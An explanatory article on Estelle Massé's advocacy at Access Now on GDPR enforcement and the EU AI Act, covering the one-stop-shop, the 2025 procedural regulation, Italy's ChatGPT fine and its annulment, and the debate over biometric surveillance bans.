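# Estelle Massé's advocacy on EU data protection and the AI Act

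## Who is Estelle Massé, and which EU laws did Massé try to shape?

Estelle Massé is a specialist in European data protection law. She worked for about ten years at Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, and is now a policy officer at the European Commission, the EU's executive. At Access Now, Massé pushed for stronger enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. She also took part in the campaigns over the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

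### Career

Massé holds a master's degree in European law from the University of Granada in Spain, according to Access Now's *Estelle Massé (Archived Bio)*. The oldest items Access Now lists under her name are digests from November 2013 of hearings on mass surveillance in the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. By June 2015 she was a policy analyst. IAPP's *Estelle Massé*, a speaker profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists her next titles as Senior Policy Analyst and Global Data Protection Lead. Her last title was Europe Legislative Manager, which she held alongside the data protection post.

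While at Access Now, Massé also sat on the Commission's multistakeholder expert group on the GDPR. According to Europalov's *Om komiteen*, a Norwegian page about the group, members help the Commission identify the problems that different stakeholders see in applying the law, and advise on how to address them. They also advise on the secondary rules that the Commission may adopt under the GDPR. This advisory role gave Massé a regular channel to the officials who oversee the law.

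Those officials later became Massé's colleagues. CPDP's *Estelle Massé*, a speaker profile from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, lists her in the international affairs and data flows unit of the Commission's justice department (DG Justice). She works on data protection and data flows worldwide, with a particular focus on Latin America and Africa. It is unclear exactly when she moved. The last item on her Access Now profile dates from 4 July 2023. The Privacy Symposium's conference page, *Estelle Massé*, lists her on two panels in May 2025 whose descriptions mention a speaker from DG Justice, so she probably changed jobs between those dates.

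One of those 2025 panels dealt with how AI law and data protection law fit together. However, all of Massé's known public texts and quotations on AI come from her time at Access Now, and none from her years at the Commission. The Commission's proposals are its own policy, not the view of one policy officer.

The work in that period went well beyond the GDPR. In 2015 it covered net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and a proposed directive on sharing airline passengers' data with the authorities. In 2018 Access Now called on the Commission to suspend the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down two years later. The 2018 work also included letters supporting the ePrivacy Regulation, proposed in 2017 to cover confidential communications and online tracking,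 and a report that mapped AI strategies in Europe more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In October 2021 Access Now and the rights group Liberties published a review of Europe's first year with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps.

### Access Now and the work of a Brussels advocate

Access Now began in 2009, during the protests over Iran's presidential election, as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online and communicate safely. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents and registered offices in Belgium, Costa Rica and the United States. It runs a round-the-clock digital security helpline for activists, journalists and human rights defenders, makes grants to small organisations, and hosts RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. The rest of its work is advocacy aimed at governments and companies. Its money comes from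 foundations, development agencies, companies, individuals and other civil society groups, and it publicly discloses this funding.

Advocates in Brussels cannot vote on laws, so much of their job is getting arguments and usable wording to the people who can, while there is still time to use them. Reports are the slowest tool. They gather evidence that others can cite for years, as Massé's anniversary reports on the GDPR did. Advocates also reply to consultations to put their positions on record with the Commission. Access Now did this in August 2021 on the AI Act and in March 2023 on procedural rules for enforcing the GDPR.

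In June and July 2021, Access Now also drafted two sets of amendments to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for two parliamentary committees. A member of Parliament can table such amendments almost unchanged.

When the passenger data proposal came back to Parliament in 2015, Access Now's *EU- PNR* described how the organisation was contacting members of the civil liberties committee together with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a coalition of civil rights groups. In December 2018 Access Now signed a letter on ePrivacy with 37 consumer organisations, NGOs and internet companies. Such letters show lawmakers how many organisations support a demand, and this one showed that some companies wanted the reform too.

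Press comment is the quickest tool and probably the weakest by itself, since it usually comes after a decision. Advocates use it to establish a public interpretation of that decision before the next vote.

### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws pass through what the treaties call the ordinary legislative procedure. Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out the steps:

- The Commission, which with few exceptions is the only body that can propose a law, sends a draft to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit.
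- Parliament works out its position in the committee responsible for the subject. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors take the politically sensitive ones.
- The two institutions negotiate. The law passes only if both approve an identical text, and they have up to three readings in which to get there.

Parliament and Council seldom need three readings. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, informal meetings between their representatives and the Commission's. The treaties do not mention these meetings, which started in the early 1990s as a convenience and became the normal way to finish a law. In *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Del Monte (2025) counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament and Council concluded 415 files in that term, 118 of them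 without any trilogue, and reached agreement at first reading in 86% of cases. The civil liberties committee, which handles data protection, had 164 trilogues, more than any other committee.

Trilogue negotiators work from a table called the four-column document. Three columns hold the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, and the fourth holds any provisional compromise. The table changes constantly, and Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss. According to Del Monte, an EU court found that the negotiators' reports back to committee did not make up for the lack of transparency, because there were no detailed and uniform minutes.

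This means advocates need to win wording early. Between 2019 and 2024, Parliament's committees adopted 187 first-reading mandates for negotiation. Opponents challenged 20 of them before the full Parliament and lost every time. Once a mandate stands, an outsider has to persuade a handful of negotiators and may not be able to see their drafts. One response is to write in the negotiators' own four-column format, as Access Now, EDRi, noyb, IT Pol and Privacy International did in July 2021 when they published a proposal for the ePrivacy Regulation.

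Massé commented on the EU's net neutrality law as it moved from proposal to deal. The Commission proposed a regulation on the telecoms market in 2013, and that December Access Now warned of loopholes in the draft. In late May and early June 2015, as negotiations neared their end, Access Now urged Parliament not to give way to the member states. The Commission, Parliament and Council reached a deal at the end of June. The next day, Access Now's *EU decides to both protect and undermine net neutrality* (2015) quoted Massé: "The text needs to be modified to be coherent and provide legal certainty." The organisation pointed to two remaining chances to amend it.

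Neither chance came to anything. Members of Parliament can amend a provisional agreement, but any change reopens negotiations with the Council, so they are under strong pressure to leave the text alone. Parliament rejected the amendments on 27 October 2015. In eTeknix's *European Parliament Votes in Broken Net Neutrality Laws*, Massé said that Parliament had left courts and national regulators to work out what the law meant. Günther Oettinger, then the commissioner for the digital economy, replied that the EU would have net neutrality rules for the first time. The two statements are compatible, because Massé was complaining that the rules were unclear, not that there were none.

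### The GDPR, its regulators and the AI Act

The GDPR dates from 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It governs how companies and public bodies may use information about people. Your Europe's *Protection des données et respect de la vie privée en ligne* (2022), the EU's guide for citizens, explains when an organisation needs a person's consent, how that person can withdraw it, and what rights people have to see, correct, transfer and delete their data. In a submission to the expert group, Access Now (2020) noted that most of the GDPR's rights and duties had existed in EU law since 1995. It said the GDPR added accountability and "data protection by design and by default", meaning that organisations must build protection into their products from the start.

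Data protection authorities are responsible for enforcement. These independent national regulators handle complaints and can impose fines. When a case crosses borders, one of them takes the lead under the one-stop-shop rule.

National data protection authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an EU body based in Brussels. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, is also a member. The Commission may attend but has no vote, according to *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)* by Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). The Board issues guidance, gives opinions on draft laws and settles disputes between authorities over cross-border cases. According to the EDPB's *Tasks and duties*, it addresses these binding decisions to the national authorities. The Board does not fine companies itself.

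The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, instead uses risk-based regulation, in which the duties on a system grow with the risk that lawmakers think it poses. It bans a few uses outright, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and places light duties or none on most others. Massé and two colleagues had argued against that design in a 2021 essay published before the proposal.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, which European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lays out:

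| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, along with definitions and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
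| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last three dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that the AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. That part gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems and added the new bans.

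A separate part of the package would amend the GDPR, the law whose enforcement Massé spent years trying to improve. Lawmakers have not finished work on this part. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026), an article on a German digital-policy news site. Its headline sums up the result as more AI training and less data protection. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores members on privacy.

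### Whose position a text records

Massé wrote the GDPR anniversary reports alone, so their arguments count as her own. Her quotes in press releases and news stories, such as the two comments on net neutrality, also count as her own. She wrote the 2021 essay on AI with co-authors, and its claims belong to all three of them because an outsider cannot tell who drafted which line.

Texts that Access Now issued in its own name are harder to attribute to Massé. The eight-page 2020 submission to the expert group uses "we" throughout and ends with Massé's name and email address as the contact. She very likely played a large part in writing it, but it states the organisation's position, as do the unsigned press releases and consultation replies on her staff profile.

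Coalition letters are even further removed from Massé's own views. EDRi sent its letter against the passenger data proposal on behalf of 33 organisations, although two members, Access Now (then called Access) and the Panoptykon Foundation, had prepared it. Such a letter contains what every signatory could accept, so it is weak evidence of what any one employee of a member would have written. The distinction between Massé's own writing and collective work matters most for AI, because much of what links her to the AI Act is co-written or organisational, while she wrote several long reports on GDPR enforcement herself.

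## Why did Massé call the GDPR an enforcement failure, and what was the remedy?

Massé thought the GDPR was a good law that its regulators enforced slowly and unevenly, especially against large technology companies. In *Four Years Under the EU GDPR*, Massé (2022) repeated a line she dated to December 2020, that the GDPR had been "a legislative success but an enforcement failure". She proposed a separate law on procedure that would leave the GDPR's rights and duties unchanged. The EU adopted such a law in 2025, but it is slower and narrower than the one she asked for.

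### From budgets to procedure

Massé's explanation of the failure changed over four anniversary reports. In 2020 she mostly blamed a lack of money. When Access Now released the second-anniversary report, it said that only nine of 30 national authorities were happy with their resources. An authority with a small budget might settle with a large company on terms that suited the company. Massé said that the best data protection law in the world, left unenforced, "risks being as useful as a chocolate teapot". Access Now wanted the Commission to take legal action against governments that underfunded their regulators.

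The release also compared 231 fines and sanctions issued by March 2020 with 144,376 complaints filed in the GDPR's first year. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because many complaints do not call for a fine.

In 2021, Access Now added procedural problems to its explanation. According to *GDPR*, its press release for the third report, the authorities themselves complained of poor communication tools, incompatible national procedures and confusion over who was in charge of a case. Access Now still thought it too early to change the law. It asked for clearer guidelines, a shared tool for the authorities, more resources, and more use of the urgency procedure, which lets an authority take temporary measures without waiting for the lead authority.

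By July 2022 Massé had decided that guidelines were not enough. Most authorities still followed their own national procedures when they worked together, and some lead authorities could not share draft decisions or investigation files with their colleagues. More staff would not solve that problem, so although Massé still asked governments for more money, her main demand was now binding EU rules on procedure.

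Part of her evidence came from a study that the Data Protection Law Scholars Network carried out for Access Now in June 2022. It found that people in different EU countries do not have an equal right to complain. Authorities differed on how to file a complaint, which complaints they accepted, what they told complainants, and what outcomes complainants could expect. These problems arise before any cross-border dispute begins, so a law that only improved cooperation between authorities would leave many of them unsolved.

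When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it argued that people rarely went to court over data protection because of the cost and a lack of information. Complaints to an authority were supposed to be the faster route. Massé found it ironic that frustrated campaigners were considering the courts again ten years later, but was wary of this because national courts do not have to coordinate with each other and may lack expertise in data protection.

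### Why cases gathered in Ireland and Luxembourg

The one-stop-shop is meant to spare people from complaining abroad and to spare companies from dealing with dozens of regulators. A cross-border case goes through these steps:

1. A person complains to the data protection authority where they live.
2. The authorities work out where the company has its main establishment in the EU, which is roughly the place where it takes decisions about the use of data.
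3. The authority in that country becomes the lead authority and investigates. The others with a stake in the case are "concerned" authorities.
4. The lead authority sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object.
5. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If the authorities cannot settle an objection among themselves, the EDPB issues a binding decision, which the lead authority then applies to the company.

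The weakness is in step 2, because a company's choice of location determines its regulator. Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and, for most purposes, Google chose Ireland. Ireland is popular partly because of its corporate tax regime, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, an article on a marketing news site. Amazon's lead authority is in Luxembourg. A few authorities therefore handle most of the important cases for the whole EU.

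Massé argued that the Irish Data Protection Commission made this worse because it often brought in other authorities late, decided the scope of cases by itself, and put its own investigations ahead of complaints from NGOs. She reported that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed about 50 cross-border cases and had not seen one resolved by June 2022. But noyb tends to pick hard cases against large companies, so its record is not typical. According to EDPB figures in Massé's report, authorities produced 209 draft decisions and 141 final ones under the cooperation procedure in 2021, so the system could close cases, though it struggled with the ones that mattered most to campaigners.

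### What the fines show

Massé (2023), in *Five Years Under the EU GDPR*, updated the totals and was slightly more hopeful. Her figures for 2022 and 2023 came from a public database run by the law firm CMS. The latest edition of CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) brings the count up to March 2026:

| Date | Fines in the tracker | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | 1,132 | €1.64 billion |
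| 12 May 2023 | 1,641 | €2.79 billion |
| 1 March 2026 | 2,685 | €6.11 billion |

The tracker misses many fines because some countries do not publish them. GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, an article on the EDPB's annual report, gives 2,161 fines for 2025 alone, worth more than €1.145 billion. Enforcement was therefore greater than Massé's figures suggest, although most of the missing fines are probably small.

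The totals also depend heavily on a few cases. Luxembourg's July 2021 fine of €746 million against Amazon made up about 45% of the 2022 total. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set the fine aside and sent the case back to the regulator.

Massé warned against using fines as the only measure. In 2023 she argued that companies had absorbed the fines and kept their business models. She wrote that some estimated the risk of a fine and then chose which GDPR duties to follow. Massé saw the GDPR as a law about rights, so she believed no company was entitled to make that calculation. Her account of how companies behave is plausible, but her evidence for it is thin. She cited a leaked Facebook document and former Amazon employees, who described poor control over data. Neither shows that a company decided to break the law because fines were unlikely.

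### What Massé wanted instead

In her 2022 report, Massé opposed a "recast", or full rewrite, of the GDPR. She argued that the problem was enforcement, which new rights and duties would not fix, and that lawmakers might weaken the existing ones if they reopened the text. A separate law could harmonise procedure without that risk. She suggested that this law give the EDPB more power over large cross-border cases and make its guidance binding.

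Massé also proposed a remedy that needed no new law. She doubted that some large technology companies really had a main establishment in the EU, because their European offices took decisions together with headquarters elsewhere, and she urged authorities to check. If a company's Dublin office did not decide how the company used data, the company could not use the one-stop-shop, and any national authority could act against it. This would quickly weaken the Irish bottleneck, but it could also expose a company to several parallel investigations, which the one-stop-shop was designed to prevent.

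In 2023 Massé turned the idea of a procedural law into a detailed timetable. Suppose that a woman in Austria complains on 1 January about a company whose lead authority is Irish:

- **By 1 February**, the authorities agree who leads, whether the complaint is admissible and what it covers. She has 15 days to object. If the authorities disagree, the EDPB decides within 15 days.
- **By 1 July**, the Irish authority finishes its investigation. It updates the other authorities at least every two weeks and hears both sides at least once.
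- **By 1 September**, it presents a draft decision. The other authorities have until the end of September to object.
- **By late October**, if nobody objects, it issues the final decision, almost ten months after the complaint.

The Irish authority has a month to deal with any objections or send the dispute to the EDPB. The EDPB then has one month to decide, or up to three in a complex case, and the Irish authority has three weeks to adopt the result. The woman gets her answer 12 to 14 months after complaining.

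These deadlines are ambitious because investigators would have only about five months to examine a company with complicated systems and well-paid lawyers. Massé also proposed a possible fast track for selected cases and a new IT system for sharing files.

### The law that the EU adopted

The Commission proposed a procedural law on 4 July 2023. Massé welcomed the idea of such a law but not the proposed text. In Access Now's *European Commission plan to improve GDPR enforcement*, she called for clear deadlines and for legislation that "empowers, not disenfranchises" people. Access Now's main complaint was that the proposal limited people's role in their own cases.

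Other campaigners agreed. In *Flaws in the European Commission's plan to fix GDPR procedures*, Ryan (2023) wrote for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the proposal removed complainants almost entirely and gave only companies the right to see the file and be heard. He also objected that it avoided strict deadlines and limited other authorities' power to intervene in a lead authority's case. In BEUC's *New Commission proposal falls short in boosting GDPR enforcement*, the European consumer organisation's deputy head said the proposal was unlikely to solve the problem.

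CCIA Europe (2023), a lobby group for technology companies, had the opposite worry, complaining that companies could not appeal against binding EDPB decisions that affected them directly. This is a serious objection to Massé's plan to strengthen the EDPB, because the more power a central body has over a company, the stronger the case for letting that company challenge it in court.

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2025. The text that the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2025) adopted, *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, differs from Massé's plan on most points:

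| | Massé's 2023 plan | Regulation as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | National and cross-border cases | Cross-border cases only |
| Settling who leads | One month | Six weeks to forward the complaint, then six weeks for the lead authority to confirm its role |
| Draft decision | Eight months after the complaint | 15 months after the lead authority confirms its role, or 12 in simple cases; one extension of up to 12 months in complex cases |
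| Complainant's right to be heard | Equal to the company's, including before the EDPB | Written comments on preliminary findings or a planned rejection; a say before the EDPB only if its decision could mean a rejection |
| Access to the file | Both sides | On request, if the decision could harm the complainant's interests; no access to confidential material or authorities' correspondence |

Under the adopted rules, the Austrian woman could wait almost 20 months for a final decision even if nobody objected and every authority met its deadline. A full extension would make that almost 32 months. A dispute before the EDPB would add about half a year.

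A step that an authority takes after a deadline also remains valid, although a court must consider the delay when someone sues the authority for not handling a complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act may take provisional measures in its own country. This partly meets Access Now's 2021 request for more use of the urgency procedure.

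Massé's side won several points. Every complaint must now lead to a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. The authority that receives a complaint decides whether it is admissible, and the lead authority must accept that decision. Authorities will share an electronic file. If they cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for a binding decision, so the Irish authority could no longer settle that question alone. But national rules on matters such as language, time limits and identification still apply, so some of the differences that the 2022 study found will remain.

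EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) welcomed the overall deadline and the duty to decide every case, but argued that lead authorities kept too much discretion. It gives the deadline for ordinary cases as 12 months, but the adopted text sets 15. EDRi also feared that a weak procedural law would become an excuse to reopen the GDPR, which Massé had wanted to avoid. Four months later, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus.

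It is too early to say whether the regulation works. The EU published it on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, and it applies from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Complaints filed before then stay under the old procedure.

### Does the diagnosis still fit?

Ireland's record on fines has changed considerably since 2022. The Irish authority has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, almost four times as much as second-placed France, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. Ireland also issued nine of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to CMS, so it would be hard to call its authority unwilling to punish large companies.

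PPC Land, citing noyb, reports that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland had announced against large companies had been paid, with billions under appeal. Much of the delay now comes after the final decision, a stage that neither Massé's timetable nor the new regulation would speed up.

The Amazon case also shows a risk in pushing regulators to work faster. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but it annulled the fine because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent. A shorter deadline would not have prevented that mistake and might make similar ones more likely.

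Massé's argument about location has held up better. Deadlines put pressure on a lead authority, but a company's choice of country still determines which authority leads. In 2022 she suggested giving the EDPB control of the largest cases, which would make that choice matter less, but the 2025 regulation does not give it that control.

### ChatGPT in Italy

In her July 2023 statement for Access Now, Massé said that the GDPR "forms the foundation" for later digital laws, including the AI Act. AI companies train models on personal data, and the GDPR determines whether they have a legal basis for doing so and what they must tell people. If regulators cannot enforce those rules, the AI Act depends on protections that people mostly lack in practice.

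Italy's case against OpenAI, which neither Massé's 2023 report nor her July statement mentions, shows how this can happen. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April and ordered changes.

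The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante continued anyway, and in November it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models, had told people too little about its use of their data, and had no system for checking users' ages.

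On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The Garante had sent only the continuing violations to Dublin, arguing that it could still punish those that were complete before Ireland took over. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion to reject this argument, holding that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

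The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. PPC Land reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, are less confident. The court held that Italy had lost its power to act, but it did not hold that Ireland had gained power over what OpenAI did before February 2024, so there may be no authority that can judge ChatGPT's launch. The scholars also warn that other AI companies could do the same by launching first and then setting up in a chosen country before any regulator finishes its case.

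The case supports Massé's view that a company's location has too much influence on enforcement, and the 2025 regulation has no rule for a company that acquires a main establishment during an investigation. But the case also suggests that the one-stop-shop doesn't cause every delay. The Garante worked without a lead authority for most of the case and still took 19 months to go from its emergency ban to a fine.

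The annulment is a first-instance ruling, which the Garante could challenge before Italy's supreme court. It is unclear whether it has done so. As of November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ended with the annulment.

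## Why did Massé want AI law built on rights, with bans on biometric surveillance?

Massé and two Access Now colleagues wanted EU law to protect people's rights against every AI system, whether or not it was classed as risky. They also believed some uses of AI were unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Their main example was remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The EU kept the risk-based design they opposed but added several bans, including a partial one on live facial recognition by police.

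### The argument of the 2021 essay

The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI proposed focusing new rules on high-risk systems. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health, and its use involved significant risks. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) criticized this plan two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Fanny Hidvegi and Daniel Leufer worked on European policy at Access Now.

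Massé and her co-authors held that people's rights are "non-negotiable" and apply at every level of risk. Companies routinely weigh risks to their own operations, but Massé and her co-authors thought it a basic mistake to weigh people's rights against a company's interests.

That is too strong as a description of EU law. The EDPB condemned remote identification in 2022 because the practice fails to strike a "fair balance" between competing interests, so it accepted that interests can be balanced. Companies also have a right of their own, the freedom to conduct a business. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that any limit on a right needs a legal justification, and that a low score in a company's risk assessment does not provide one.

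The paper also argued that a company assessing its own product gains by understating the risk, because a lower rating means fewer duties and an earlier launch. Massé later made a related complaint about companies that chose which GDPR duties to follow. The strength of the incentive to understate risk depends on the chance of getting caught, so the argument is partly about enforcement.

Even an honest assessor can misclassify a harmful system. The essay's example is software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Many people consider it trivial, but it regularly misgenders trans and gender non-conforming people. If a shop used it, the White Paper's test might well have exempted it, because retail is not an obvious high-risk sector. The Commission's proposal partly answered this objection by replacing the test with a list of high-risk uses, but a list can also miss harmful uses that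 nobody thought to include.

Finally, the authors argued that some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights however carefully people run them. They named remote biometric identification, automated gender detection and other kinds of behavioural prediction. In their view, calling these uses "high-risk" would wrongly suggest that safeguards could make the risk acceptable.

This last argument is the only one that leads to bans, and it does not require a rights-based law. A risk-based law can also ban a use by treating its risk as unacceptable, as the AI Act does. The deeper disagreement was about uses that would not be banned, where the authors wanted protection for people affected by any system and the Commission wanted most duties to apply only to a few listed systems.

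### The GDPR as a model

Supporters of the Commission's approach often cited the GDPR as a precedent. Massé and her co-authors replied that the GDPR is a rights-based law that contains some risk assessments. It gives people rights over their data and obliges organisations to respect them. Risk matters only in specific places, such as the rules on data breaches. They quoted the Working Party 29, the EDPB's predecessor, as saying that organisations must respect these rights "regardless of the level of the risks".

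That reading is sound, but the same statement also supports the other side, because it described the risk-based approach as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". Under that approach, a hospital may need stricter measures than a sports club, although both must respect people's rights.

Defenders of the AI Act can argue that it works in much the same way, because people keep their data rights whatever class a system falls into. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. But GDPR rights cover only personal data, and the Commission's 2021 proposal gave people no clear way to complain about a harmful AI system. The final Act lets them complain to the authorities.

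### Impact assessments for every system

The essay's main remedy, apart from bans, was a mandatory human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system would affect people's rights. It would cover all AI applications in the public and private sectors, before use and regularly afterwards. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to develop or use the system. Access Now had already asked for this in June 2020 in *Trust and excellence*, its response to the White Paper.

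Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags possible welfare fraud. Under the White Paper, officials would first ask whether both the sector and the use were high-risk, and if not, most of the new rules would not apply. Under the essay's plan, the city would first have to show that the software did not violate anyone's rights. A risk assessment could still help decide what should follow from that result.

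The essay is less clear about who should carry out the assessments. One passage says they should be done "by independent experts and regulators", while another leaves it to the developer or user to prove its case. Companies that wrote their own assessments would have an incentive to play down problems, which is also the essay's criticism of risk ratings. Independent review would reduce that problem, but it would need very many qualified reviewers, and the essay does not discuss where they would come from.

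### The case against remote identification

The essay's most urgent demand was a ban on "biometric mass surveillance", campaigners' term for using biometric data to watch or track people indiscriminately in public spaces. Access Now and 61 other European organisations had called for the same ban. The essay has little on how the technology works, which Access Now explained more fully in its *Submission to the consultation on the European Data Protection Board’s guidelines 05/2022* (2022), a response about police use of facial recognition.

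Facial recognition has two uses. One-to-one verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. One-to-many identification compares a face with a database to find out who the person is. If police use identification to look for 50 suspects in a station that 100,000 people pass through, the cameras have to scan everyone.

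Some commercial systems make this distinction less clear. At the 2020 Roland Garros tennis tournament, according to the reply, cameras checked whether people entering a space had enrolled in advance. Companies often call this "authentication", which sounds like a passport check, but such cameras can also scan people who never enrolled.

Access Now argued that a biometric scan interferes with a person's rights even if it finds no match and the system deletes the data at once. It also argued that exceptions undermine a ban. Police can use live identification in an emergency only if the cameras and software are already in place. Passers-by cannot tell when the system is on, so some may avoid protests or other lawful activities.

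Police could also search old footage to trace a journalist's sources or find out who had visited an abortion clinic. Access Now therefore wanted to ban identification after the event as well.

### The case for police exceptions

Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that member states pushed for law enforcement exceptions after a cross-party majority in Parliament had voted for a total ban on biometric surveillance. Legal scholar Asress Gikay also argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*.

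The case for exceptions is strongest when a child has just gone missing. Police with a photograph might be able to use station cameras to find the child before a kidnapper leaves the city. The child has rights too, including the right to life. A scan that is limited to a few hours and one face, and that needs a judge's approval, seems a small intrusion by comparison. Governments can make a similar argument about an imminent terrorist attack.

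Access Now's best reply came from a joint opinion by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, in which they warned that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify continuous use. This is a good argument against an exception for finding criminal suspects, but a much weaker one against a search for one missing child. The objection about permanent infrastructure applies to both. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reports a similar worry that authorities would find new uses for a system once they had built it. The weight this worry deserves depends on how well courts and regulators can hold police to the original purpose.

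### Who wrote Access Now's submissions?

Massé's staff profile lists three later texts on these subjects, but they contain little that is clearly her own:

- **April 2021.** Access Now's *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems* is an unsigned press release on the AI Act proposal. It quotes Leufer on the weakness of the bans and Massé on the lesson of the GDPR, that "the enforcement chapter of this future regulation will matter a lot".
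- **August 2021.** Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) names no author and gives Leufer as the contact.
- **June 2022.** The reply on police facial recognition gives Leufer and Caterina Rodelli as contacts. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi contributed the part on verification and identification.

Massé shares responsibility for the essay's call for a ban on biometric surveillance, but Access Now and its partners made the detailed case for it. Her only individual statement in these texts is about putting people's rights at the centre of the law and enforcing it.

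The organisation's position also changed after the essay. In August 2021 it called the proposal a "workable framework" and asked for impact assessments only from users of high-risk systems. Where the GDPR required a data protection impact assessment, the organisation accepted that, and it asked for a human rights assessment only in the remaining cases.

By May 2022, Access Now was leading the drafting of coalition amendments titled "Future Proofing the Risk-Based Approach of the EU AI Act", which Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* lists with the coalition's others. The change was probably tactical. Once the Commission had proposed a risk-based law, campaigners had a better chance of amending it than replacing it.

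### What the final Act bans

Parliament backed a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023 but gave way in the December negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The Act that emerged has eight bans, compared with four in the Commission's proposal. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a law firm's guide, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* describe their limits:

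| Access Now's demand in August 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban biometric identification in public spaces, by anyone and for any purpose | Bans live use by police, with exceptions |
| Ban identification after the event too | Allows it as a high-risk use |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it in workplaces and education |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits |
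| Ban sorting people by traits such as ethnicity or political views inferred from their bodies | Bans certain types of biometric categorisation |

The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. This ban affects companies such as Clearview AI, which Access Now had named as a provider that the original proposal would not cover.

Article 5 lets police use live identification for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as kidnapping, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out. The Commission had proposed a threshold of three years.

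Each use needs specific authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. Police must normally complete a fundamental rights impact assessment first. In urgent cases they can start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act. A member state must also pass a law to allow such use, so it can keep the ban complete by not passing one.

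Article 5 of the AI Act does not stop companies from selling live identification systems, or private users such as shops from using them. But the GDPR restricts what those users may do with biometric data, so a use that the AI Act allows may still be illegal.

### Identification after the event

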